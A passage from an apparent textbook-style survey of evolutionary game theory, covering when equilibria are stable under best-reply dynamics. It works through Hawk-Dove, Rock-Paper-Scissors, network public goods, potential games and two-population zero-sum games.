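If population 1 still wants to match but population 2 wants to mismatch, population 2's slope at the midpoint becomes −1/(2ε). The product of the two slopes is then negative, so the midpoint is stable at every noise level. At ε = 0.25 the eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i. Population 1 moves towards population 2's behaviour while population 2 moves away from population 1's, so a disturbance circles the midpoint instead of building up. One circuit takes about 3.1 units of time, after which only 4% of the disturbance is left.

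### Payoffs that depend on both populations

Two groups of drivers who share a road slow down their own group as well as the other one. In such cases each best-reply function depends on both states:

dx/dt = B₁(x, y) − x

dy/dt = B₂(x, y) − y

Let a be the slope of B₁ with respect to x, and d the slope of B₂ with respect to y. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian become a − 1 and d − 1. Its trace is a + d − 2 and its determinant is (1 − a)(1 − d) − bc. Both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, so the equilibrium is stable if

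a + d < 2 and (1 − a)(1 − d) > bc.

With a = d = 0, the first condition always holds and the second reduces to bc < 1.

A mixed version of Hawk-Dove shows how much own effects can matter. Suppose each agent meets a member of their own population with probability p and a member of the other population otherwise. Hawks earn 1 − 2z more than Doves, where z is the share of Hawks among the agents one might meet. With logit choice at ε = 0.25, the slope with respect to z at the even split is −2. The own slopes are then −2p and the cross slopes −2(1 − p), so stability requires

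(1 + 2p)² > 4(1 − p)²,

which holds when p is above 1/4. If more than a quarter of meetings are within an agent's own population, the even split is stable. If fewer are, a small difference between the populations grows, with one becoming mostly Hawks and the other mostly Doves. As the noise level falls towards zero, the threshold rises to one half.

The populations may also revise at different rates. If agents in population 1 revise s times as often as those in population 2, both entries in the first row of the Jacobian are s times as large. Without own effects, the trace is −s − 1 and the determinant is s(1 − bc). Neither sign depends on the value of s, which is positive, so relative speed changes how fast a disturbance shrinks or grows but not which it does.

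With own effects, the sign of the determinant still does not depend on the relative speed s, but the trace becomes s(a − 1) + (d − 1). If the own slopes a and d are both below 1, the trace is negative at any speed. Relative speed can therefore affect stability only if a or d is above 1.

For example, suppose that teenagers and parents choose between two cafés. Teenagers want to be with other teenagers and away from parents, with a = 1.5 and b = −2. Parents want to keep an eye on the teenagers but dislike crowding one another, with c = 1 and d = −1. On their own, the teenagers would all end up in one café, because a is above 1. But the parents follow them there, which drives the teenagers away. The determinant is positive and the trace is 0.5s − 2, so the even split is stable if the teenagers revise less than four times as often as the parents. If they revise more often than that, the parents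 react too slowly to keep the split stable.

A matrix is *D-stable* if it remains stable when each row is multiplied by any positive number, which corresponds to changing how fast each population adjusts. Milchtaich gives essentially this condition for two players who adjust continuously. Each player's marginal payoff must fall as their own action rises, and the product of these two effects must exceed the product of the effects that each player's action has on the other's marginal payoff.

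### Revising all at once

The slope-product rule assumes that agents revise at different times. Suppose instead that everyone in both populations revises simultaneously in every period. A gap of v in population 2 produces a gap of bv in population 1 in the next period, which produces a gap of bcv in population 2 in the period after. The gaps shrink only if bc lies between −1 and 1.

The two rules agree when the product bc is positive but can differ when it is negative. In the game where one population matches and the other mismatches, bc is −4 at ε = 0.25. Gradual revision leads back to the midpoint, but under synchronized revision a gap of 0.01 from the midpoint becomes −0.04 after two periods and 0.16 after four.

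When players take turns, as in Cournot's process, stability also requires the product of the best-reply slopes to be below 1 in absolute value. Milchtaich gives an example in which player 1's payoff is −x² + 3xy and player 2's is −y²/2 − xy. The best replies are x = 1.5y and y = −x, so the product is −1.5. Gradual adjustment leads to the equilibrium at zero. But if the players take turns starting from y = 1, they choose x = 1.5, y = −1.5, x = −2.25 and so on, moving away from it.

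*Learning in Markets* (2021) finds a similar threshold for two firms that compete by exerting effort and revise their efforts simultaneously. Their efforts converge only when the ratio of their abilities, r, lies between 1/(3 + 2√2) and 3 + 2√2, or roughly between 0.17 and 5.8. In the standard form of this contest, the product of the slopes is −(r − 1)²/(4r), which reaches −1 at those two ratios. The product is never positive, so gradual adjustment would be stable at any ratio.

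Between these extremes, a fraction h of agents might revise in each period. Hofbauer shows that an eigenvalue λ of the continuous process then becomes a multiplier of 1 + hλ per period, and the equilibrium is stable if every multiplier has absolute value below 1. For the eigenvalues −1 ± 2i, this requires h below 0.4. An equilibrium that is stable in the continuous process therefore stays stable when h is small enough, but can become unstable when h is larger. An equilibrium with a positive eigenvalue is unstable for every h, because 1 + hλ is above 1.

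The difference between simultaneous and gradual revision matters when Cournot's market has more than two firms. If all n firms exceed their equilibrium output by the same small amount, each firm's best reply falls by (n − 1)/2 times that amount. With simultaneous revision, three firms swing between too much and too little forever, and with four or more the swings grow. With gradual revision, the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms, and a shared excess disappears faster the more firms there are. The choice of rule therefore depends on when players actually revise. The gradual rule suits large populations whose members decide at scattered times, while the stricter simultaneous rule suits a few firms that all set their output on the same day each year.

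### Many players on a network

With more than two players or populations, the Jacobian has more rows, and the condition applies to all its eigenvalues. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) study a case with a simple answer in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*. People in a network each contribute to something that their neighbours also enjoy, such as heating in a block of flats. A person's best contribution is 1 − δS, where S is their neighbours' total contribution, or zero if 1 − δS is negative.

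Let G be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of people who contribute and a 0 everywhere else. Under gradual adjustment, each eigenvalue λ of G gives an eigenvalue −1 − δλ of the Jacobian. The most negative eigenvalue of G, λmin, is the one that threatens stability, and the equilibrium is stable if

δ < 1/|λmin|.

For two linked people, λmin = −1, so the condition is δ < 1. This agrees with the slope-product rule, since both slopes are −δ and their product is δ².

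A ring of four people has λmin = −2, so the equilibrium in which everyone contributes equally is stable only if δ is below 1/2. Above 1/2, a small disturbance can grow, with two people on opposite sides of the ring contributing more and the other two less, until one pair contributes 1 each and the other pair contributes nothing.

Yann Bramoullé and colleagues published this kind of condition in 2014. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that it also holds when one randomly chosen person at a time jumps straight to their best reply, provided that everyone who contributes nothing strictly prefers to do so. They also find the speed of convergence. In the time it takes each person in the ring to revise once on average, the distance from equilibrium eventually falls by about 18% at δ = 0.4, but by only 2% at δ = 0.49.

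The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine how long convergence takes. Misiak and Dziubiński compare a hub linked to four others with a ring of four plus one isolated person. The two networks have the same eigenvalues. In simulations, convergence becomes very slow near δ = 1/2 in the ring but not in the hub network. One reason is that the person at the hub stops contributing once δ reaches 1/4, and the four who continue have no links to one another. The condition depends on the network of people who contribute, which changes with δ.

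With two populations, a negative product guarantees stability under gradual adjustment, but this guarantee does not hold with more populations. When three populations each respond to the next, disturbances can grow into lasting cycles even if the product is negative.

### Where smooth best replies come from

In Cournot's duopoly and the network game, best replies are smooth because actions are numbers and a small change in what others do changes the best action only slightly. When agents choose from a short list of strategies, the best reply can jump from one strategy to another, so something else has to smooth the response.

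One possibility is noise, and Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, describe two versions of it. In the first, each strategy's payoff receives a random shock every time an agent chooses, so the strategy that is better on average doesn't always look better. In the second, agents choose the probability of playing each strategy, and their payoff is reduced by a penalty for precision that grows as any probability gets close to zero. Both versions can produce the logit rule. The second covers more cases, because every smooth best-reply function that comes from random shocks also comes from some penalty of this kind, but not the reverse.

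Noise also moves the rest points, so they are exact equilibria of a slightly different game. Hofbauer and Hopkins note that this matters little when noise is low. Except in unusual cases, each Nash equilibrium has a rest point close to it, and the distance between them goes to zero as the noise does.

Alternatively, agents may make no mistakes but have different payoffs. Suppose that in the coordination game each agent gets a personal bonus θ, which may be negative, from the first strategy. The agent chooses that strategy when θ is above 1 − 2y. As y rises, only agents close to indifference switch, so the slope of the best-reply function is twice the density of θ at 1 − 2y. If θ is spread evenly between −w and w, the slope at the midpoint is 1/w, and the midpoint is unstable if w is below 1. If θ has a logistic distribution, the best-reply function is the logit rule, and the 2% of agents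 who use the minority strategy at ε = 0.25 are those who prefer it.

Diversity creates a complication, because the average no longer fully describes the population. Half the agents may use the first strategy, but they may or may not be the half who like it most. Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, model the behaviour of every payoff type separately and prove that the average nevertheless follows its own equation,

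dx/dt = B(x) − x,

where B(x) is the average of all the types' best replies. This works because everyone revises at the same rate, and everyone's best reply depends only on the average. The wrong half could be using the first strategy at the midpoint, and the average would still stay at one half while agents sorted themselves out. After three units of time, 95% of agents would have revised.

They also prove that an equilibrium of the full process is stable exactly when the corresponding average is stable under the simpler equation. This holds for Lyapunov, asymptotic and global stability, and the results extend to several populations. The Jacobian test can therefore use two averages instead of a separate share for every type in each population.

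The simplification fails if agents with more to gain switch sooner. *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity* (Zusai, 2017) gives an example in which people decide whether to join a platform. The payoff from joining is (49x − 1)/20 when a share x has joined, and the payoff from staying out ranges from 0 to 3 across people. The average equation has rest points at 0, 0.2 and 0.25. The slope of the best-reply function is 1.02 at 0.2 and 0.98 at 0.25, so 0.25 is stable.

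Zusai starts with a quarter of the population on the platform, the quarter with the best outside options. Each of them would gain at least 1.5 by leaving, while nobody outside would gain more than 0.56 by joining. Under best-reply dynamics, departures and arrivals balance, and the share stays at 0.25. In Zusai's alternative, people switch at a rate equal to the cube of their gain. Departures then far outnumber arrivals, and in the simulation the share drops below 0.1, after which it can only fall towards zero.

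The test can still be useful for diverse populations despite this. Zusai's starting point has the equilibrium average, but almost half the population is making the wrong choice, so it is not a small disturbance. For *potential games*, in which all payoffs are slopes of a single function, Zusai proves that the average equation still identifies the locally stable equilibria under a wide class of switching rules. But the size and kind of disturbance that an equilibrium survives can change. Zusai (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, objects more generally that tracking only the average is equivalent to assuming one representative type of agent, which leaves out any effect of who is making which choice.

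### Strict and mixed equilibria of finite games

In a game with finitely many strategies, a strict equilibrium passes the test. Every agent's best reply stays the same after a small enough disturbance, so both slopes are zero and both eigenvalues are −1. With a little logit noise, the slopes are positive but small. In the coordination game, the slope at the rest point near 1 is about 0.17 at ε = 0.25 and 0.0009 at ε = 0.1. That rest point does not exist when ε is above 0.5.

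When actions are continuous, even a strict equilibrium can be unstable. Suppose we change the sign of one term in Milchtaich's example, so that player 2's payoff is −y²/2 + xy. The best replies are then x = 1.5y and y = x. The equilibrium at zero is strict because each player's action is the only best reply to the other's. But the product of the slopes is 1.5 and one eigenvalue is about 0.22, so the equilibrium is unstable. This can happen because, with continuous actions, even the slightest move by one player changes the other's best reply.

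*Smooth Fictitious Play in N×2 Potential Games* (2019) notes that exact best replies are discontinuous. They jump at the mixed equilibria of finite games, so the exact dynamics have no Jacobian there.

In the coordination game, the Jacobian at the midpoint has no finite limit as the noise level ε shrinks, because the slope of the smoothed best reply there, 1/(2ε), grows without limit. When both populations want to match, the positive eigenvalue, 1/(2ε) − 1, grows with it. This fits the exact process, which can leave the midpoint at full speed after any displacement, however small. When one population wants to mismatch, the real parts of the eigenvalues stay at −1 while the rotation gets ever faster.

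The signs of the eigenvalues stay the same once noise is low, even though the eigenvalues themselves have no limit. For games with two strategies in each population, the signs are usually enough to determine stability. Hofbauer and Hopkins report Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch's result that, in almost all such games, the smoothed process behaves like exact best-reply dynamics, whatever form the noise takes. With three or more strategies, a mixed equilibrium can be stable under one form of noise and unstable under another.

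## Which equilibria are stable within a single population?

One test of stability within a single population uses the payoffs directly. Unlike the Jacobian test, it applies to exact best replies, and in some games it proves that the population reaches equilibrium from every starting state.

### Strict equilibria

Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable, even with exact best replies. Suppose everyone uses strategy k, and k is the only best reply. Payoffs are continuous, so k remains the only best reply at every state within some distance r of the equilibrium. From any of these states the population moves straight towards the equilibrium, so it stays within distance r and converges.

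The distance r can be large. In a coordination game from Sandholm, agents who match earn 1, 2 or 3 depending on which of three strategies they match on. The worst convention is for everyone to use the first strategy, yet the population returns to it after any disturbance that moves fewer than a quarter of the agents. The threshold is a quarter because the first and third strategies both earn 0.75 when a quarter of the agents use the third and the rest use the first.

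Strict equilibria are also stable under many other rules. Sandholm measures a population's distance from equilibrium by the average payoff its members would lose by not using the equilibrium strategy k, with payoffs evaluated at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, this loss shrinks under any rule that moves the population roughly toward higher payoffs, including rules based on imitation. Under best-reply dynamics, it shrinks at a rate equal to its current size.

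None of this helps with Hawk-Dove, whose only equilibrium is mixed. There, stability depends on how payoffs change near the equilibrium.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price described the relevant property in 1973. Let Ax be the list of payoffs in state x, and let y·Ax be the average payoff in that state of a small group whose members use the strategies in proportions y. An equilibrium x* is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, if

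x*·Ax > x·Ax

for every other state x close enough to x*. After any small displacement, a group that still used the equilibrium proportions would earn more than the population's average.

In Hawk-Dove, the even split is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) because, when a share x of the population plays Hawk, an evenly split group earns 2(x − ½)² more than the population's average. In the two-strategy coordination game, where x is the share playing one of the strategies, such a group earns 2(x − ½)² less than the average, so the even split is not an ESS.

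Maynard Smith and Price define x* as an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if it meets two conditions. No alternative earns more against x* than x* earns against itself, and if an alternative earns the same, x* earns more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself. A strict equilibrium is always an ESS because every alternative earns less against it than it earns against itself.

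The evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) was originally defined for animals that all use the same mixed strategy and face mutants with a different one. In a population game, agents use pure strategies and care about their own payoffs, not a group's average. Sandholm therefore values the ESS only as a condition that guarantees stability, not as a description of how agents decide.

The condition becomes simpler at an *interior* ESS, meaning one that uses every strategy. All strategies then earn the same at x*, so (x − x*)·Ax* = 0. The ESS inequality gives (x − x*)·Ax < 0. Let z = x − x* be the displacement, a list of changes in shares that sums to zero. Subtracting the equation from the inequality leaves

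z·Az < 0.

Doubling z multiplies z·Az by four without changing its sign, so the inequality holds for large displacements as well as small ones.

The vector Az lists how the displacement z changes each strategy's payoff. The product z·Az is negative if strategies that gain users tend to lose payoff relative to those that lose users. For example, moving a share h of the population from Dove to Hawk lowers the Hawks' payoff by 3h and the Doves' by h, so z·Az = −3h² + h² = −2h².

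### Why the population converges

Hofbauer proved that a slightly weaker condition is enough for global stability. If z·Az ≤ 0 for every z that sums to zero, the set of equilibria is globally asymptotically stable under best-reply dynamics. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that changes in only one direction along every path. Here it is

V(x) = (best available payoff) − (average payoff).

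V is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. While b is the best reply, V = (b − x)·Ax and dx/dt = b − x. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −V + (b − x)·A(b − x).

If payoffs stayed fixed, V would fall at rate V, because revising agents exchange the average payoff for the best one. Their moves also change payoffs, which adds the term (b − x)·A(b − x) to V's rate of change. The components of b − x sum to zero, so the condition makes this term zero or negative. V therefore falls at a rate of at least V, and after time t it is at most e⁻ᵗ times its starting value.

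V does not jump when the path turns towards a new best reply, because the best payoff and the average payoff both change continuously. V therefore goes to zero from any starting state, so the population converges to the set of equilibria. Because V never rises, a population that starts close to the set stays close to it.

If the game has an interior ESS, it is the only equilibrium, and every path reaches it in finite time. At any other state, some strategy earns less than the best, so revising agents leave at least one strategy out. Their target b is therefore on the boundary of the state space, even when x is close to the ESS. This keeps b − x from becoming small, so (b − x)·A(b − x) stays below some negative number −c, and V falls at a rate of at least c until it reaches zero.

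### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Suppose a win pays w, a loss costs l and a draw pays nothing. Each pair of strategies contributes w − l times the product of their changes in share, so

z·Az = (w − l)(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃) = −(w − l)|z|²/2,

where |z|² is the sum of the squared changes. The last step uses the fact that the changes sum to zero. If w is greater than l, the even three-way split is an interior ESS, and every path reaches it.

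If w = 2, l = 1 and everyone starts on Rock, Paper earns 2 and the average payoff is 0, so V = 2. The population moves towards all Paper, so b − x is −1 for Rock, 1 for Paper and 0 for Scissors. Then |b − x|² = 2 and (b − x)·A(b − x) = −1, so V initially falls at a rate of 2 + 1 = 3.

As Paper spreads, Scissors becomes more profitable. The two strategies have equal payoffs when 60% of agents use Paper, and the path then turns toward Scissors. The table shows the population through its first four turns.

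| Time | Rock | Paper | Scissors | V | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Paper |
| 0.92 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.560 | Scissors |
| 1.45 | 0.235 | 0.353 | 0.412 | 0.145 | Rock |
| 1.63 | 0.366 | 0.293 | 0.341 | 0.058 | Paper |
| 1.72 | 0.337 | 0.348 | 0.315 | 0.027 | Scissors |

The population changes direction infinitely many times, but each leg takes less time than the one before. Together the legs take log 6, or about 1.79, units of time, and the population then stops at the even split. Just before it stops, V is almost zero but still falling at a rate of about 1/3.

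If w equals l, z·Az is always zero and V falls at a rate equal to V. The population approaches the even split but never reaches it. If l is greater than w, z·Az is positive and the population ends up cycling. The even split is the only equilibrium in all three cases, so a unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence.

### Mixtures that leave some strategies out

An ESS need not use every strategy. Suppose Hawk-Dove has a third strategy, Club. When two Club players meet, each gets a payoff of 2, and when a Club player meets a Hawk or a Dove, both get 0. Everyone playing Club is a strict equilibrium, but an even split of Hawks and Doves with no Club players is also an ESS.

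Near that split, Hawks and Doves earn about 1/2 and club members earn almost nothing. If a share s has joined the club and the rest are evenly split, a member earns 2s and an outsider earns (1 − s)/2, so members earn less than outsiders when s is below 0.2. Below that share, members leave as they get the chance to revise, and the population approaches the equilibrium but never reaches it.

The global theorem does not apply here, because z·Az is positive for a displacement towards the club. Hofbauer notes that an ESS is still locally asymptotically stable when it leaves some strategies unused. Sandholm describes a proof that covers several other rules, provided the ESS is *regular*. This means that every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use, and that z·Az is negative for shifts among the strategies in use. The proof adds a penalty to the Lyapunov function for each agent on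 an unused strategy. Agents leave these strategies because they earn less, and the condition on z·Az then ensures that the population converges to the ESS.

### Non-linear payoffs and the payoff Jacobian

When payoffs are not linear in the shares, there is no single matrix A. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, replace it with the *payoff Jacobian* DF(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of the payoffs with respect to the shares at state x. They call a game *stable* if

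z·DF(x)z ≤ 0

at every state x, for every z that sums to zero. With linear payoffs DF(x) is just A, and this is the condition in Hofbauer's theorem. The conclusion also carries over. V again falls at least as fast as its own size, so the set of equilibria is globally asymptotically stable under best-reply dynamics.

Hofbauer and Sandholm describe such games as having self-defeating externalities. When some agents switch strategies, the payoff of their new strategy rises by no more than the payoff of their old one.

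Suppose, for example, that a motorway takes 20 + 40x⁴ minutes when a share x of drivers use it, and a back road always takes 30. If a share h of drivers switches from the back road to the motorway, then z·DF(x)z = −160x³h², which is never positive. In equilibrium, both roads take 30 minutes and about 71% of drivers use the motorway. The population converges to this equilibrium from any starting state.

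The eigenvalues of the payoff Jacobian do not determine stability, because that matrix is not the Jacobian of the dynamics. In Hawk-Dove, the payoff Jacobian A has rows (−1, 2) and (0, 1) and eigenvalues −1 and 1. The positive eigenvalue does not imply instability, because its eigenvector raises the shares of Hawks and Doves by the same amount, and the shares must sum to 1. Every nonzero displacement z that keeps the sum at 1 satisfies z·Az < 0, so the even split is globally stable.

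The Jacobian of the dynamics also depends on how agents choose. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with logit choice, the Jacobian at the even split is A/(3ε) − I, where ε is the noise level and I is the identity matrix. If w = 2, l = 1 and ε = 0.1, its eigenvalues for possible displacements are about −2.67 ± 8.66i. The corresponding eigenvalues of A are about −0.5 ± 2.6i and do not depend on ε.

### Potential games

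In a potential game, the payoffs are the partial derivatives of a single function f, the *potential*. Along any path of the best-reply dynamics,

df/dt = F(x)·(b − x) = V(x),

where F(x) is the list of payoffs. The potential therefore rises whenever the population is out of equilibrium, at a rate equal to the gap between the best payoff and the average.

With random matching, a game has a potential if the two players in every match receive the same payoff. The potential is then half the average payoff. In Sandholm's coordination game it is

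f(x) = ½(x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²).

This game has seven equilibria, three uniform and four mixed. The uniform ones are the only local maxima of the potential f and the only stable equilibria. More generally, an equilibrium of a potential game is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local maximum of the potential and has no other equilibria arbitrarily close to it. A population near such a maximum cannot move away, because the potential would have to fall.

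A local maximum of f need not be the global maximum. In the coordination game, f is 0.5 when everyone uses the first strategy and 1.5 when everyone uses the third, but both states are stable.

A rising potential does not always mean rising payoffs. In the two-road example, the potential is 10x − 8x⁵ − 30, which is largest at the equilibrium, where everyone's journey takes 30 minutes. But the average journey would take only 26.2 minutes if 47% of drivers used the motorway. If everyone starts on the back road, the population passes through this state on its way to equilibrium, and the average journey then lengthens to 30 minutes.

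A potential game is also stable if its potential is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. The two roads meet this condition, but the coordination game does not, because its potential is convex. Some stable games have no potential, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors with w at least l.

Convergence depends less on how agents revise in potential games than in stable games. The potential rises under any rule that moves the population in a direction of higher payoffs, even if agents do not choose the best reply. In stable games, such a rule does not guarantee convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct one for standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, where w equals l, that cycles from many starting states. Agents favour strategies that earn more than average but largely avoid one if the strategy it beats is also doing well. Payoffs in this game push the population around the equilibrium, neither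 towards it nor away, so a slight outward bias in the rule is enough to prevent convergence.

### Is the ESS condition necessary?

The ESS condition guarantees stability under smoothed best replies as well as exact ones. Hofbauer proved that if z·Az ≤ 0 for every z that sums to zero, the smoothed dynamics have a single rest point, which is globally asymptotically stable. If the game has an interior ESS, this rest point approaches it as the noise goes to zero.

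*Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) extended this to stable games with non-linear payoffs, whatever the distribution of the payoff shocks. It also considered finite populations over an unlimited time. Random choices will occasionally move such a population far from any equilibrium, so it cannot settle permanently, but the fraction of time it spends near the rest point approaches 1 as the population grows. In potential games with finitely many rest points, a large population spends almost all its time near those that are Lyapunov stable.

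Hofbauer shows that a near-converse is also true. If an isolated interior equilibrium has a stable rest point nearby under every admissible form of smoothing once the noise is low, then z·Az ≤ 0 for every z that sums to zero. A form of smoothing is admissible if it comes from a smooth penalty for precision, as the logit rule does.

The argument uses a formula from the economist Ed Hopkins. Near an interior rest point, the Jacobian of the smoothed dynamics is approximately

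(1/ε)CA − I.

The symmetric matrix C describes how strongly choices respond to payoff differences, and depends on the form of the noise. If z·Az is positive for some displacement z, we can choose a form of noise under which agents respond strongly to payoff differences along z and hardly at all to others, so that C is close to the matrix with entries zᵢzⱼ. The Jacobian then has an eigenvalue close to (z·Az)/ε − 1. This is positive when ε is small, so the equilibrium is unstable under this form of noise.

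The result is slightly weaker than the ESS condition because it allows z·Az to be zero. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, z·Az is always zero, and the even split is stable under every admissible smoothing but is not an ESS.

The condition is demanding because it requires stability under *every* smoothing. An equilibrium that fails it may still be stable under logit choice, for instance, so an analyst who knows how agents make mistakes can sometimes conclude that the equilibrium is stable. But someone who doesn't know the form of the noise has little reason to rely on a mixed equilibrium that fails the condition. The condition is also informative about other kinds of learning. *A Note on Best Response Dynamics* (1999) finds that as noise vanishes, the stability of mixed equilibria under smoothed best replies agrees with their stability under a broad class of evolutionary dynamics.

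### State-robustness

Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, call an equilibrium *state-robust* if its mixture of strategies remains a best reply at every state close enough to it. The mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove does not meet this criterion. They propose it because whoever reports the state of a population may have measured it slightly wrongly.

With 51% Hawks, an evenly split group averages 0.48 but Doves earn 0.49, so the even split is no longer a best reply. Since Hawk-Dove has no other equilibrium, it has no state-robust equilibrium, and neither does standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. Sun and Guo prove that in all but exceptional games with linear payoffs, only strict equilibria are state-robust.

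Some equilibria with ties are exceptions. Suppose the first strategy always earns 0 and the second earns −x, where x is the share of agents using it. Both earn 0 when everyone uses the first. This equilibrium is state-robust because the second strategy earns less than the first whenever anyone uses it. It is also asymptotically stable under best-reply dynamics.

For mixed equilibria, the two criteria conflict. When 51% of the population plays Hawk, the average payoff is 0.4798, slightly less than the 0.48 an evenly split group would earn against that population. The even split therefore satisfies the ESS condition, but it is not a best reply there because Dove earns more. Dove's higher payoff also leads players to switch from Hawk, which brings the population back to the even split. If the even split were still a best reply at 51%, Hawks and Doves would earn the same and nobody would have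 a reason to switch.

No mixed equilibrium can be both state-robust and asymptotically stable. Sun and Guo prove that a mixed equilibrium is state-robust only if the strategies in use earn identical payoffs at all nearby states. Nearby mixtures of those strategies are then equilibria too, so a population displaced to one of them can stay there.

Sun and Guo's criterion, state-robustness, suits the problem of advising someone who will act only once, and they do not present it as a test of dynamic stability. Suppose an adviser estimates that half the population are Hawks and tells a client to toss a coin, when the true share is 51%. Because the client acts only once, it doesn't matter that the population would later return to one half. The advice is wrong, as the criterion indicates, but following it lowers the client's expected payoff by only 0.01. State-robustness depends only on whether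 a better reply exists, however small the gain. For a population whose members keep revising, dynamic stability is more useful, and the mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove is a sound prediction.

### Agents with individual states

In all these games, agents in the same population differ only in their current strategy. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues, 2025) also gives each agent a state that changes with the agent's actions. In its example, mobile devices share a wireless channel. Transmitting at high power gives a clearer signal but interferes with other devices and drains the battery faster. A strategy is a policy that specifies how much power to use at each battery level.

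A strict equilibrium remains locally asymptotically stable in this setting under rules based on imitation, on comparing pairs of policies, or on comparing each policy with the average.

For mixed equilibria, Pedroso and colleagues assume that batteries drain and recharge much faster than agents revise their policies. Each policy then has a nearly steady distribution of battery levels, and its average payoff can serve as the payoff in an ordinary population game. If that game is stable, the population ends up within any chosen distance of the equilibrium set, provided the difference in speeds is large enough. A regular ESS has the same property for paths that start nearby. These results are weaker than convergence, because the population may keep moving within that distance. They also require agents to respond continuously to payoffs, which rules out exact best replies.

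## Can a mixed equilibrium be stable between two populations?

In Hawk-Dove within one population, extra Hawks make Hawk less profitable than Dove, so the population returns to the even split. If agents meet only members of another population, extra Hawks in population 1 don't affect payoffs in population 1. They change payoffs in population 2, and whether the disturbance shrinks depends on how population 2 reacts. A mixed equilibrium can still be stable between two populations, but it is reliably stable only when their interests conflict.

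### Two strategies in each population

Suppose payoffs are linear in the shares and there is a mixed equilibrium at (x*, y*). The first strategy's payoff advantage over the second is then

α(y − y*) in population 1 and β(x − x*) in population 2,

where α and β are constants. In the coordination game both are 2.

With smoothed choice, more revising agents choose the first strategy as its advantage grows, so the slopes of the two best-reply functions have the same signs as α and β. The slopes get steeper as noise falls. The equilibrium is stable when their product is below 1, so if αβ is negative, it is stable at every noise level. If αβ is positive, the product exceeds 1 at low noise. One eigenvalue is then positive and the other negative, and the equilibrium is a *saddle*, which attracts paths from certain directions and repels all others.

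The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is a saddle. With exact best replies, only paths that start on the line x + y = 1 reach it. From (0.6, 0.4), for example, both shares reach one half at the same moment. From (0.61, 0.4), y reaches one half while x is still 0.508, and both populations then move towards the first strategy.

The standard game of conflict is *matching pennies*, in which population 1 earns 1 if the two choices match, population 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns nothing. Here α is 2 and β is −2, and the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). With exact best replies, a path that starts at (1, 0.5) turns at

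(0.5, 0.25), (0.333, 0.5), (0.5, 0.625), (0.6, 0.5)

and so on. Its distance from the equilibrium at successive turns is 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, 1/10, and each circuit is quicker than the last. The first takes about 1.6 units of time and the second about 0.6.

### Why conflict leads to equilibrium

The same convergence occurs in every zero-sum game between two populations, however many strategies it has. Let A be the matrix of population 1's payoffs and B the matrix of population 2's. Let V₁ be the gap between the best available payoff and the average payoff in population 1, and V₂ the same gap in population 2. While the best replies b₁ and b₂ stay the same,

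dV₁/dt = −V₁ + (b₁ − x)·A(b₂ − y)

dV₂/dt = −V₂ + (b₂ − y)·B(b₁ − x).

The terms −V₁ and −V₂ appear for the same reason as in a single population. The other two terms are the effect of each population's movement on the other's gap. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so these two terms cancel. The total gain available from deviating, V = V₁ + V₂, then satisfies

dV/dt = −V, or V(t) = e⁻ᵗV(0).

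Both gaps remain continuous where a path changes direction, so this holds along the whole path. The populations therefore converge to the set of equilibria from any starting state.

In matching pennies, V is the distance of x from one half plus the distance of y from one half. It falls by 63% in each unit of time but never reaches zero, so the populations never reach the equilibrium. By contrast, a single population playing Hawk-Dove reaches its even split in finite time, because its own movement reduces the gap further.

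### Games that are zero-sum after rescaling

Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum, but the result also covers many others, because best replies stay the same if we multiply all of one population's payoffs by a positive number or add an amount that depends only on the opponent's strategy. Hofbauer and Hopkins call a game a *rescaled zero-sum game* if these changes can make it zero-sum. If they can instead give both players the same payoff in every match, the game is a *rescaled partnership game*.

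In fare inspection, for example, passengers either pay a fare of 2 or travel free and risk a fine of 10. Inspectors spend 1 to check a passenger and earn 5 for catching one without a ticket. In equilibrium, 80% of passengers pay and inspectors check 20% of the time. The two sides' payoffs do not add up to a constant, since they total −3 when a paying passenger is checked and 0 when a non-paying one is not. But passengers and inspectors have opposing interests, and doubling the inspectors' payoffs and adding suitable constants makes the game zero-sum, so the passengers' gap plus twice the inspectors' gap shrinks as e⁻ᵗ.

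With two strategies per population, almost every game belongs to one of the two classes, depending on whether αβ is negative or positive. With more strategies, both classes are special. Let ξ and η be any displacements of the two populations, each a list of changes in shares that sums to zero. A game is in one of the classes only if a single nonzero number c satisfies

cξ·Aη = η·Bξ

for every such pair. If c is negative the game is rescaled zero-sum, and if c is positive it is a rescaled partnership game.

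Play still converges in rescaled zero-sum games when choices are smoothed. Hofbauer and Hopkins add the penalty for precision to each population's payoff and measure the gaps with the adjusted payoffs. The weighted sum of the gaps is a strictly convex function of the state, so it is zero at only one point, and it falls along every path. The smoothed dynamics therefore have a single rest point, which is globally asymptotically stable at every noise level.

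### Why the eigenvalues sum to zero

For games outside this class, Hofbauer and Hopkins examine the Jacobian of the smoothed dynamics. At a rest point it is

J = QH/ε − I,

which has the same form as the single-population Jacobian, (1/ε)CA − I. The matrix H converts a displacement of the two populations into changes in payoffs. Its blocks are

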